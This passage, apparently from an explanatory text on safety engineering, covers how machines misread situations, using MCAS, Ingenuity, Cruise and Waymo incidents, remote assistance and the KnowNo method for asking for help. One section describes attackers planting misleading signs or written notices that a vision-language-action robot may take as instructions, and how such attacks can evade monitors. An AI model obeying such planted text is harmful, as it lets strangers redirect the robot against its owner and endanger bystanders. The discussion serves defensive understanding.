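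Weaker corrections are the simplest remedy. If the robot corrects only half of each old measurement, its offsets are 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0, and the swings die away. But the robot also takes longer to return to its line, and a steady disturbance such as a sideways slope pushes it further off course.

Filtering out noise can cause the same oscillation. If the software averages the last five readings, independent random errors shrink by more than half. But the readings used are now two steps old on average, and the limit on a stable correction drops from 200 per cent to about 95. A robot that was stable when correcting 120 per cent of each fresh reading would swing ever more widely with this filter. An engineer who adds a filter therefore usually has to weaken the correction as well.

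NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity had a timing error of this kind on Mars. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains how it navigated. Motion sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and the software added up these measurements to estimate position, speed and tilt. Small sensor errors would soon have accumulated, so a downward-facing camera photographed the ground 30 times a second to correct them. For each picture, the software read the time it was taken, predicted where rocks and ripples in the sand should appear, and used the difference between prediction and picture to correct its estimates. The controls responded to these estimates 500 times a second.

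About 54 seconds into Ingenuity's sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, one picture was lost. The loss alone would have mattered little, but every later picture arrived with the wrong time attached. The software compared each one with a prediction for a different moment, found a mismatch and corrected for an error that did not exist. Ingenuity flew the first leg of its route at 4 metres per second. At that speed, a timing error of one picture, or a thirtieth of a second, would make the ground appear about 13 centimetres out of place. The helicopter began to sway back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked.

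Ingenuity nevertheless landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had left a large stability margin, so the controls could tolerate considerable errors, including timing errors, before the swings grew out of control. The software also ignored the camera during the last part of every descent, to keep its motion estimates smooth. Once it did so, the helicopter stopped swaying and levelled out. The motion sensors alone would have been too inaccurate for a long flight, but they were accurate enough for a few seconds.

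### Relying on one sensor

Filtering and repeated checks do not help if a sensor keeps giving the same wrong reading. This happened on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which responded to a high angle by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

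The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on Lion Air flight 610, found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. A workshop had miscalibrated the left sensor during an earlier repair. The accident flight was the first of the day, so MCAS used that sensor.

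In a working loop, pushing the nose down lowers the measured angle and the pushing stops, but here the faulty reading stayed high. The pilots could counter each push with an electric switch that moved the stabiliser back, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed again. One push could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and it had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement available, so two uncorrected pushes could take it to its limit.

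The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew went through 12 activations in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they cut off electric power to the stabiliser and flew on with manual control. The captain left this out of the written report, and the mechanics did not find the faulty sensor. According to KNKT, an alert for disagreement between the two sensors would probably have led them to it. Boeing had meant the alert to work on every 737 MAX, but the installed software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had not bought.

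KNKT traces the reliance on one sensor to the way Boeing rated the risk. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours and does not require a second sensor. In doing so, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. KNKT argues that the failure belonged in the "hazardous" class, where the limit is one in 10 million. It estimates from the Lion Air failure that the sensor failed about once in a million hours on the 737 MAX, which meets the first limit but not the second. An estimate based on a single failure is very uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because one sensor is not enough if pilots cannot be relied on to correct a fault.

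Wrong angle readings also set off MCAS in the second crash. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane, and it criticised the Ethiopian investigators for leaving out the evidence for this. If the NTSB is right, the two sensors failed for unrelated reasons, a repair error and a bird strike, and MCAS responded to both failures with repeated nose-down commands.

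According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time. Boeing based that limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A smaller limit would switch MCAS off needlessly, and a larger one would let more faulty readings through.

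Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third sensor could outvote the faulty one, but it would add equipment and maintenance. When the two readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the new software gets part of this benefit by taking the middle value of the two readings and its own previous output. Suppose the previous output was 4 degrees and the right sensor still reads 4, but a fault makes the left sensor jump between 1 and 8. The middle value is 4 every time, so the jumps have no effect. But if the left sensor is stuck at 4 while the true angle rises to 9, the readings differ by only 5 degrees, and the software keeps using 4.

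If an electrical fault makes a sensor's failure obvious, MCAS carries on with the other sensor instead of switching off. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Two limits reduce the harm from a wrong reading that gets past the comparison between the two sensors. MCAS can now push the nose down only once for each period of high angle of attack, and it switches off before it has moved the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the control column alone.

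Redundancy helps only if the sensors fail independently, and two vanes of the same design can both ice up in the same cloud. It also doesn't correct errors that arise after the measurement. Ferreira and colleagues note that a backup sensor can replace a defective one but cannot help a network recognise an overturned truck, since both sensors would show the truck clearly.

### Leaving room for measurement error

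Like Simplex and Backtrack, the revised MCAS has separate thresholds for starting and resetting, so it can start again only after the angle has fallen well below the value that triggered it. The size of the gap between the thresholds depends on the measurement error. Suppose the delivery robot slows to a crawl when a person is within 2 metres, and its distance readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If somebody stands exactly 2 metres away, half the readings fall on each side of the threshold. With ten readings a second, the robot would change speed about five times a second.

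If the robot returns to normal speed only when a reading exceeds 2.3 metres, it wrongly speeds up about once every 75 seconds. But it also keeps crawling when somebody comes within 2 metres and then steps back to 2.2, although it would have passed at normal speed if that person had stood at 2.2 metres all along. A wider gap between the slowing and release distances reduces the switching further but wastes more time.

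Because of measurement error, a robot also has to keep extra distance from obstacles. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the true distance to a wall is at least the minimum it needs, its software has to add about 3.1 standard deviations, or 31 centimetres, to that minimum. The same applies when a control barrier function sets the speed. In open spaces, the extra distance makes little difference. But a robot 70 centimetres wide has only 25 centimetres on each side when it passes through a 1.2-metre gate, so if its software requires 31, it will stop in front of the gate every time.

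Averaging four independent readings halves the error and reduces the margin to about 15 centimetres, so the robot can go through. Collecting those readings takes 0.3 seconds, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 30 centimetres in that time, more than the space it has. At 0.2 metres per second it would travel only 6 centimetres, so averaging is too slow for normal driving but works well if the robot slows down for the gate. The margin covers only random errors, so the robot may still scrape the gatepost if the sensor consistently reads 30 centimetres too far.

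## What happens when a machine misreads the situation?

The delivery robot at the gate lacked an exact measurement of its distance from the gatepost. A machine can also misread a situation when all its measurements are correct. Suppose somebody has fallen and is sitting on the pavement ahead, unable to get up. The robot's software identifies a person in the camera image and measures the distance to the centimetre, but predicts that the person will walk on, as pedestrians usually do, so the robot drives towards them.

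Before acting on a measurement, the software has to work out what an object is, what has just happened, whether what it noticed a few seconds ago is still true, and how strongly to respond. Any of these steps can go wrong even when every sensor works. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, to distinguish it from a broken part or a programming mistake. Companies that run driverless taxis in the United States have to report safety defects to NHTSA, so some of their cars' misreadings are unusually well documented.

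### Detecting a hazard but responding too weakly

On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came to water too deep to drive through on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles (64 kilometres) per hour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall the software. It described the defect as a tendency to slow down without stopping for such water on faster roads, where a car that enters a flood may go out of control.

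Waymo did not give a cause. The software may have estimated that the water was shallow enough to drive through, or it may have rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous, since another car could hit the taxi from behind.

Slowing down is a good compromise for many uncertain hazards. If an object in the road might be a child, a lower speed makes a collision both less likely and less harmful. Slowing down helps much less with deep water, which can disable or carry away even a slow car, and its main benefit there is extra time to look. At 64 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, and at half that speed it needs only 10. It could slow down early, keep examining the water, and start braking 10 metres before the edge unless it had established that the water was shallow. A car that stopped only for water that was definitely too deep would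 drive in whenever it remained unsure.

The interim remedy was meant to keep cars from facing this decision. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, and it applied the restrictions to all 3,791 affected vehicles. This narrowed the operational design domain, so fewer cars should encounter a flooded high-speed road. But the restrictions depend on somebody predicting where floods are likely. If a water main burst on a dry day, a car could face the same choice with the same software. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a May letter to the company, confirmed that the permanent remedy was still under development.

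A machine can also respond wrongly because it gives priority to another hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It lists failing to recognise the zone and giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards as separate causes. As a repair, a better camera might help a car recognise a construction zone but would not change how it weighs hazards.

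### Misjudging what has just happened

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. She stopped in a traffic lane, and a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

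The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of its review with a California regulator. Cruise commissioned the work, and Koopman advises readers to assume it presents the most favourable picture possible. The table combines the review's timeline with Koopman's.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The software detects the woman and classifies her as a pedestrian |
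| −7.7 | It predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan point to a possible collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then classifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
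| 0 | The car hits her at 30 kilometres per hour |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel rotation and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software had the information to anticipate the first collision almost two seconds before it happened. It compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the car's own path, but not with each other. With 20 road users nearby, comparing each with the car takes 20 comparisons, and comparing them all with one another takes another 190, which a computer can do quickly. Deciding which results deserve a response is harder, because predicted paths cross all the time in a city and people usually adjust before they collide. A car that braked for every such crossing would very often brake unnecessarily.

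The Nissan's collision with the woman was a much stronger warning. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had commanded full braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her. She had only just landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to appear there would have needed to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, so a car that treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had time to stop.

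The review nevertheless concludes that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. Its conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, since people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea that the software should have tracked her through the first crash, using the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a developer's feeling about what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

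The most harmful misjudgement came after the impact. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that one part of the software detected collisions and chose a response based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Here the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision and made the car pull over.

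Exponent traced this to an error in the software's estimate of the woman's position. She was low on the ground and very close to the car, where the car's body blocked much of the laser sensors' view. The software also had trouble classifying her, but that made no difference at this point, because after a collision it treated any object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The position error led it to misjudge where the impact had occurred, so it applied the wrong rule instead of the one for hitting a person.

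The car's map also contained an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore did not accept the location as a stopping place, and the car moved on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even though it had misclassified the collision. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that a system has to remain safe despite them.

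The car moved again one twentieth of a second after stopping. Its left side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped again because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Like the delivery robot's check for wheel slip, this check detected that the car was not moving as expected, although it gave no information about a person. Without it, the pullover might have continued for up to 30 metres.

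Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that, it reported, would have kept the car stationary. Using past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving a million miles a month, that is once every ten months to about eight years. The estimate is rough, but such a low rate may explain why ordinary testing had not exposed the problem.

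By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's motor vehicle department believed the company had concealed the dragging. Koopman considers this failure to disclose it, more than the crash, the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

### Forgetting what is still true

Cruise's software had tracked the woman for more than 36 seconds when it lost her. Even if she moved as fast as the Nissan that hit her, about 10 metres per second, she had to be within 20 metres two seconds later, and that area included the Cruise car's lane. The car eventually braked because its software detected an occupied space ahead and allowed for the possibility of a person. But the software had not connected that obstacle with the pedestrian who had just disappeared a few metres away.

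A Waymo car lost important context when something temporarily blocked its view of an officer directing traffic at a junction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before its view was blocked, and that a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall about two weeks later. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles that could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

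This suggests that the car had stopped correctly and then moved off once the officer was out of view, although neither article describes the decision in detail. A car that based each decision only on its current camera image would make this mistake. The hand signal overrides the traffic light while the officer is in view, but when a bus passes between the car and the officer, the image shows an ordinary junction, perhaps with a green light.

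Software can avoid the mistake by distinguishing between "the officer has gone" and "I cannot see whether the officer has gone". Suppose the software is 95 per cent sure that an officer is still directing traffic, and it would detect an officer who was there in 90 per cent of clear images. One clear image without an officer should lower the probability to 66 per cent. A second should lower it to 16 per cent and a third to 2 per cent, provided the detection errors are independent. But if a bus fills the view, the software could not detect the officer even if the officer were there. A hundred such images should leave the probability close to 95 per cent, falling only slowly as time passes because the officer might have finished work.

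A simpler rule is to remember every instruction for a fixed time, but no single time works well. If the car remembers a stop signal for two seconds and the bus blocks its view for four, it drives off too early. If it remembers the signal for a minute, it may sit at an empty junction long after the officer has left. It would be better to keep the instruction until the officer gives another one or a clear view shows that nobody is directing traffic. The same principle applies when the signal stays visible. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

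Remembering an officer's instruction isn't always enough, because the officer also directs other drivers. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a collision in May 2026 at a junction in Austin, Texas, where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and entered the junction. Another car, directed by an officer, then entered from the side. The Waymo car slowed to give way, but the two cars collided and both needed towing. Nobody reported an injury. The report does not mention a blocked view or state whether an officer had signalled the Waymo car to go, so it does not establish who was at fault. The collision does show why a gap in traffic is a less reliable sign that it is safe to go at such a junction than at an ordinary one. The gap may exist only because an officer is holding cars back, and it can close as soon as the officer waves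 them on.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that these cases are hard because driving involves social behaviour as well as rules. When a police car weaves slowly across a freeway with its lights on, most drivers stay behind it even if they have never learned what the manoeuvre means, but a Waymo car tried to pass one. Hogan also asks what would happen if the person waving a car through a red light were not a police officer.

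### When somebody supplies false context

Hogan's question introduces misreadings that people cause deliberately. Nobody arranged the flood, the crash or the hidden officer to fool anyone, but a person can give a machine false context with, for instance, a misleading sign or a picture of an object that isn't there. The stop sign on a billboard can mislead a machine in the same way by accident.

Extra sensors help with some deceptions. If somebody projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, a camera may show a person, but a laser scanner will measure flat tarmac. The software can treat that disagreement as evidence that the pedestrian isn't real. Extra sensors don't help with a fake sign printed and mounted on a real post, because the camera, the laser scanner and the radar can all correctly detect a sign, but none of them can detect whether the road authority put it there.

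Robots that understand written language may also mistake text in their surroundings for instructions. A vision-language-action model receives its instructions in words, and its cameras may also capture words on walls, boxes and signs. If the model does not reliably separate its owner's instructions from text in the scene, a stranger could influence the robot by posting a notice. The planned movement may still be smooth and the scene may look ordinary, so a monitor that checks for jerky plans or strange images would be unlikely to raise an alarm.

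Detection rates from ordinary testing are a poor guide to how well a monitor will detect deliberate deception. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of misleading signs in a test. If signs on the road are misleading by accident and similar to those in the test, it should catch about 95 per cent of them too. But someone who finds a sign that the monitor misses can use it repeatedly, and the monitor may miss it every time.

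A more promising defence is to compare a sign's message with other information. A speed limit of 120 kilometres per hour makes no sense on a narrow street beside a school. A car could check the sign against its map and the behaviour of other traffic, and use the lower limit while they disagree. Maps go out of date, though, and a car that always followed its map would ignore a genuine temporary sign at a building site. The car can safely respond to an unverified sign by becoming more cautious, within reason, while requiring better evidence before becoming less cautious. An attacker could still stop the car with a false stop sign, which would be a nuisance on a quiet street and dangerous on a motorway.

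### Checking the interpretation

In the flood, the Cruise crash in San Francisco and the officer's junction, the cars had already sensed the crucial fact. One had detected the water, another had captured the woman's legs on camera, and the third had detected the officer and obeyed. A sharper camera would only have given each car a better picture of what it had already sensed. At one point in the Cruise crash, a sensor under the car might have helped by locating the woman, but the software would still have had to recognise that detection as a reason not to move.

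A cross-check works best when it uses information that did not contribute to the original judgement. Cruise's software used a poor estimate of the woman's position to conclude that there had been a side collision. A second program using the same estimate would probably have reached the same conclusion. The wheel sensors provided independent evidence. All four wheels should turn normally after a light knock on the side, so a wheel that did not suggested that the conclusion might be wrong. The software used this evidence to stop the car, but only after it had been moving for four seconds.

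Koopman also recommends that after a collision, the car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, before it moves. The software could keep a list of the people it had tracked in the last few seconds. If the car hit something and one of those people was missing, it would stay still. If the car applied this rule all the time, it would hardly move in a busy street, because people constantly disappear behind vans and into doorways. Collisions are rare enough for the delay to be acceptable. Suppose one collision in 100 leaves somebody trapped, and checking takes two minutes. The car would then block a lane for a total of 200 minutes for each person it avoided dragging.

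The software can also choose a response by comparing the consequences of each option if its account is wrong. Staying put after a minor side collision would have made Cruise's car block a lane for a while, whereas pulling over with somebody underneath would cause terrible injuries. Staying put was therefore the better choice even if a side collision was much more likely. The same reasoning favours stopping before water of unknown depth, unless a vehicle close behind makes a sudden stop more dangerous than the water. The software does not need to identify the situation correctly, as long as the real one is among the possibilities it considers. Cruise's designers would have had to anticipate that somebody might be underneath the car and include that possibility in the software.

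When no response is acceptable under every plausible interpretation of the situation, the machine can wait for a person to assess it, although a remote helper can also give the wrong answer. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should not have moved without approval from the company's remote assistance centre. Staff there connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but by then the car was already pulling over.

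## What can human helpers add when the machine is unsure?

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. A helper may be able to interpret things the software cannot, such as a police officer's gesture. But help takes time, the helper can be wrong, and hundreds of vehicles may need help at once.

### From request to answer

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked. Most replies describe similar systems. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, likens its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend.

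Waymo's cars usually send a request to a human agent when the software encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. They also send some requests when the software could confidently proceed, as an extra check. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, so the system passes each request to an available agent with the right certificate.

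At Zoox, the person who answers a car's request for help can see and hear what its sensors detect and see what it is about to do. Motional's staff have only the outside cameras and sensors and the car's proposed plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area.

A human helper may answer with a fact, an approval or a suggested path. The driving software treats the answer as one more input and can reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Tesla's staff can also drive a car themselves, as a last resort, at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used it only in training.

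Vehicles behave differently while waiting for help, depending on the company and the situation. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's letter, its cars keep making their own decisions and settle most questions before an agent replies.

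Remote assistance is too slow to prevent a collision. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay is about 0.15 seconds for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 3.5 metres in 0.25 seconds. But the person also has to understand the scene and respond, and Waymo says only that the whole process takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In five seconds, the car would travel about 70 metres.

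After a collision, Waymo's cars alert staff, who can confirm that it happened, but the cars are designed to pull over with or without that confirmation. This gets a car out of traffic even if the connection fails. It also means the car can move without the human approval that Koopman recommends, so its own check for people underneath has to be reliable.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside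 it.

A Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars had failed to stay stopped for school buses.

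The report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It raises the questions of whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation. The agents without US licences are overseas, and this one was in Michigan. A picture a fraction of a second old should still have shown the stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not describe what the agent saw.

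A car's ability to reject advice is most useful when the car has strong evidence of its own, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is less useful when the car has asked for help because its software was unsure, but the software can still weigh the answer against its earlier estimate. Suppose the software was 90 per cent sure that the bus's signals were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. A "No" should lower the estimate to about 16 per cent, which is still far too high to drive past children. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to 0.4 per cent, provided the two agents' errors were independent. A "Yes" would not need a second opinion, because the car would just stay where it was.

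The wording may also have made a mistake easier to make. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have been an answer to either part. Checking what other drivers did would have made things worse here, since four of them had already passed the bus.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its human assistant should be judged together for safety. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly by itself and broke the law only after the assistant helped it.

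### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A car sometimes sends a request to a human agent to confirm that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small. With so many lights out, requests surged and a backlog formed. Fortune reports that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

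Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that once a car has sent such a precautionary request at a dark signal, it waits for an agent to deal with the request before moving. This differs from the general description in Waymo's letter to Markey, in which the cars settle most questions by themselves.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including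 the one at the substation. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

A backlog can grow quickly even when there are only slightly too few agents. Suppose 40 agents each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 80, while 100 requests arrive every minute. The backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 7.5 minutes for an answer. If requests then fall to 60 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour.

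Either ten more agents or a 20 per cent cut in requests would have prevented this backlog. Poor management could make it worse. If a quarter of the answers come too late to be useful and those cars send new requests, 20 extra requests join the queue every minute and the backlog grows twice as fast. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a weak system for sorting and assigning requests may have contributed to the delays in San Francisco, but labels this as speculation.

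Smith also points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. If five cars are stuck in a line, helping the last one first achieves nothing, because it cannot move until the cars ahead of it do. Answering requests in order of arrival ignores this, and it also gives a car that is blocking a fire engine no priority over one on an empty street.

Waymo responded mainly by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and send fewer requests. By March 2026 it could message the whole fleet during an outage so that the cars would not need to send a request at every dark signal, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company also promised better emergency planning and more training for emergency crews.

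Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. That would have prevented new trips, although cars already on the road would still have needed somewhere to park. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, was more concerned about the helpers. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she calls for federal regulation of remote operations, including a requirement that companies have backup for catastrophic failures. Both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

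Waymo's change should help in another blackout, and it costs less than keeping hundreds of spare agents for a rare emergency. Koopman's example of an earthquake is harder to handle. A message about dark traffic lights would not help cars deal with damaged roads and fallen wires, and the earthquake might also cut the phone networks that carry the message. Backup agents could not help without a connection either, so the cars need a way to get out of traffic on their own.

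### Staffing and rules

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines. The specialists who deal with collisions and the police are all in the United States. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its vehicles receive help.

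The staffing figures don't show how often agents answer questions from Waymo's cars. If all 70 agents were constantly busy and took 30 seconds per answer, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so that would be about one answer every three miles. The true rate could be far lower, because the company needs agents in reserve for busy periods.

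Waymo was also slow to release figures about the blackout. At a regulator's conference in January, it said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and allow local officials to order driverless vehicles out of an emergency zone. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote assistants must have training and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a vehicle. The DMV told the California Assembly that a foreign licence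 is enough. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that only people who drive vehicles remotely need a special permit, although an earlier draft required one for assistants too.

The 30-second limit protects emergency crews but does not apply to requests from the cars themselves. Companies must also report vehicles immobilised in a traffic lane, but the definition of "immobilised" covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocked a junction for eight minutes and then drove on after an agent answered would not count, so the new reports could leave out many stops caused by a backlog.

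Sometimes a person at the scene has to take over. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car, switched off the automated driving while in contact with the company, and drove the car to a nearby garage. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's account, this took less than three minutes. This approach works for one car, but San Francisco officials argue that self-driving car companies already rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled vehicles.

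Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced plans for a law on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### Deciding when to ask

A machine should ask for help often enough to avoid preventable mistakes, but not so often that it overloads its helpers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask. In its method, KnowNo, the model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. The robot discards the unlikely ones. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

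Practice examples determine which actions count as unlikely. Suppose an engineer collects 19 instructions for the delivery robot, each with a known correct action, and the lowest probability the model gives any of those correct actions is 0.15. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15. By the same reasoning as for alarm thresholds, it will discard the correct action for a new instruction at most 5 per cent of the time. Told to leave a parcel "by the door", the robot might give the front door 0.55, the side door 0.40 and the garage 0.05. Two actions remain, so it asks a person which door to use. If the front door had received 0.93, only that action would have remained and the robot would have gone ahead.

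In tests with simulated and real robots, KnowNo met its target success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. How often a robot has to ask depends on how good the model's probabilities are. If the model had given one of the 19 correct actions a probability of only 0.02, the robot would have to keep nearly every option and would ask almost every time. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore gives the model worked examples of reasoning about similar ambiguous instructions. This reduced unnecessary questions while keeping the statistical guarantee.

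The guarantee holds only if people answer correctly and new situations resemble the practice examples. If the robot asks about 30 per cent of its tasks and people answer 5 per cent of those questions wrongly, the limit on failures rises from 5 to 6.5 per cent. The guarantee also does not limit how many robots ask for help at the same time, and in a blackout a whole fleet may face the same unfamiliar situation within minutes.

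KnowNo also doesn't account for how long an answer takes or how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the robot has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong door, and a mistake delays the customer by 20 minutes. Choosing without help then causes an average delay of two minutes, so the robot should wait 30 seconds for an answer, but not the 7.5 minutes in the overloaded queue. A car beside a school bus should wait however long the queue is, because driving on could kill a child. At a dark traffic light, the car has a third option, which is to use information about the power cut and treat the junction as a four-way stop. An agent's answer would then add little.

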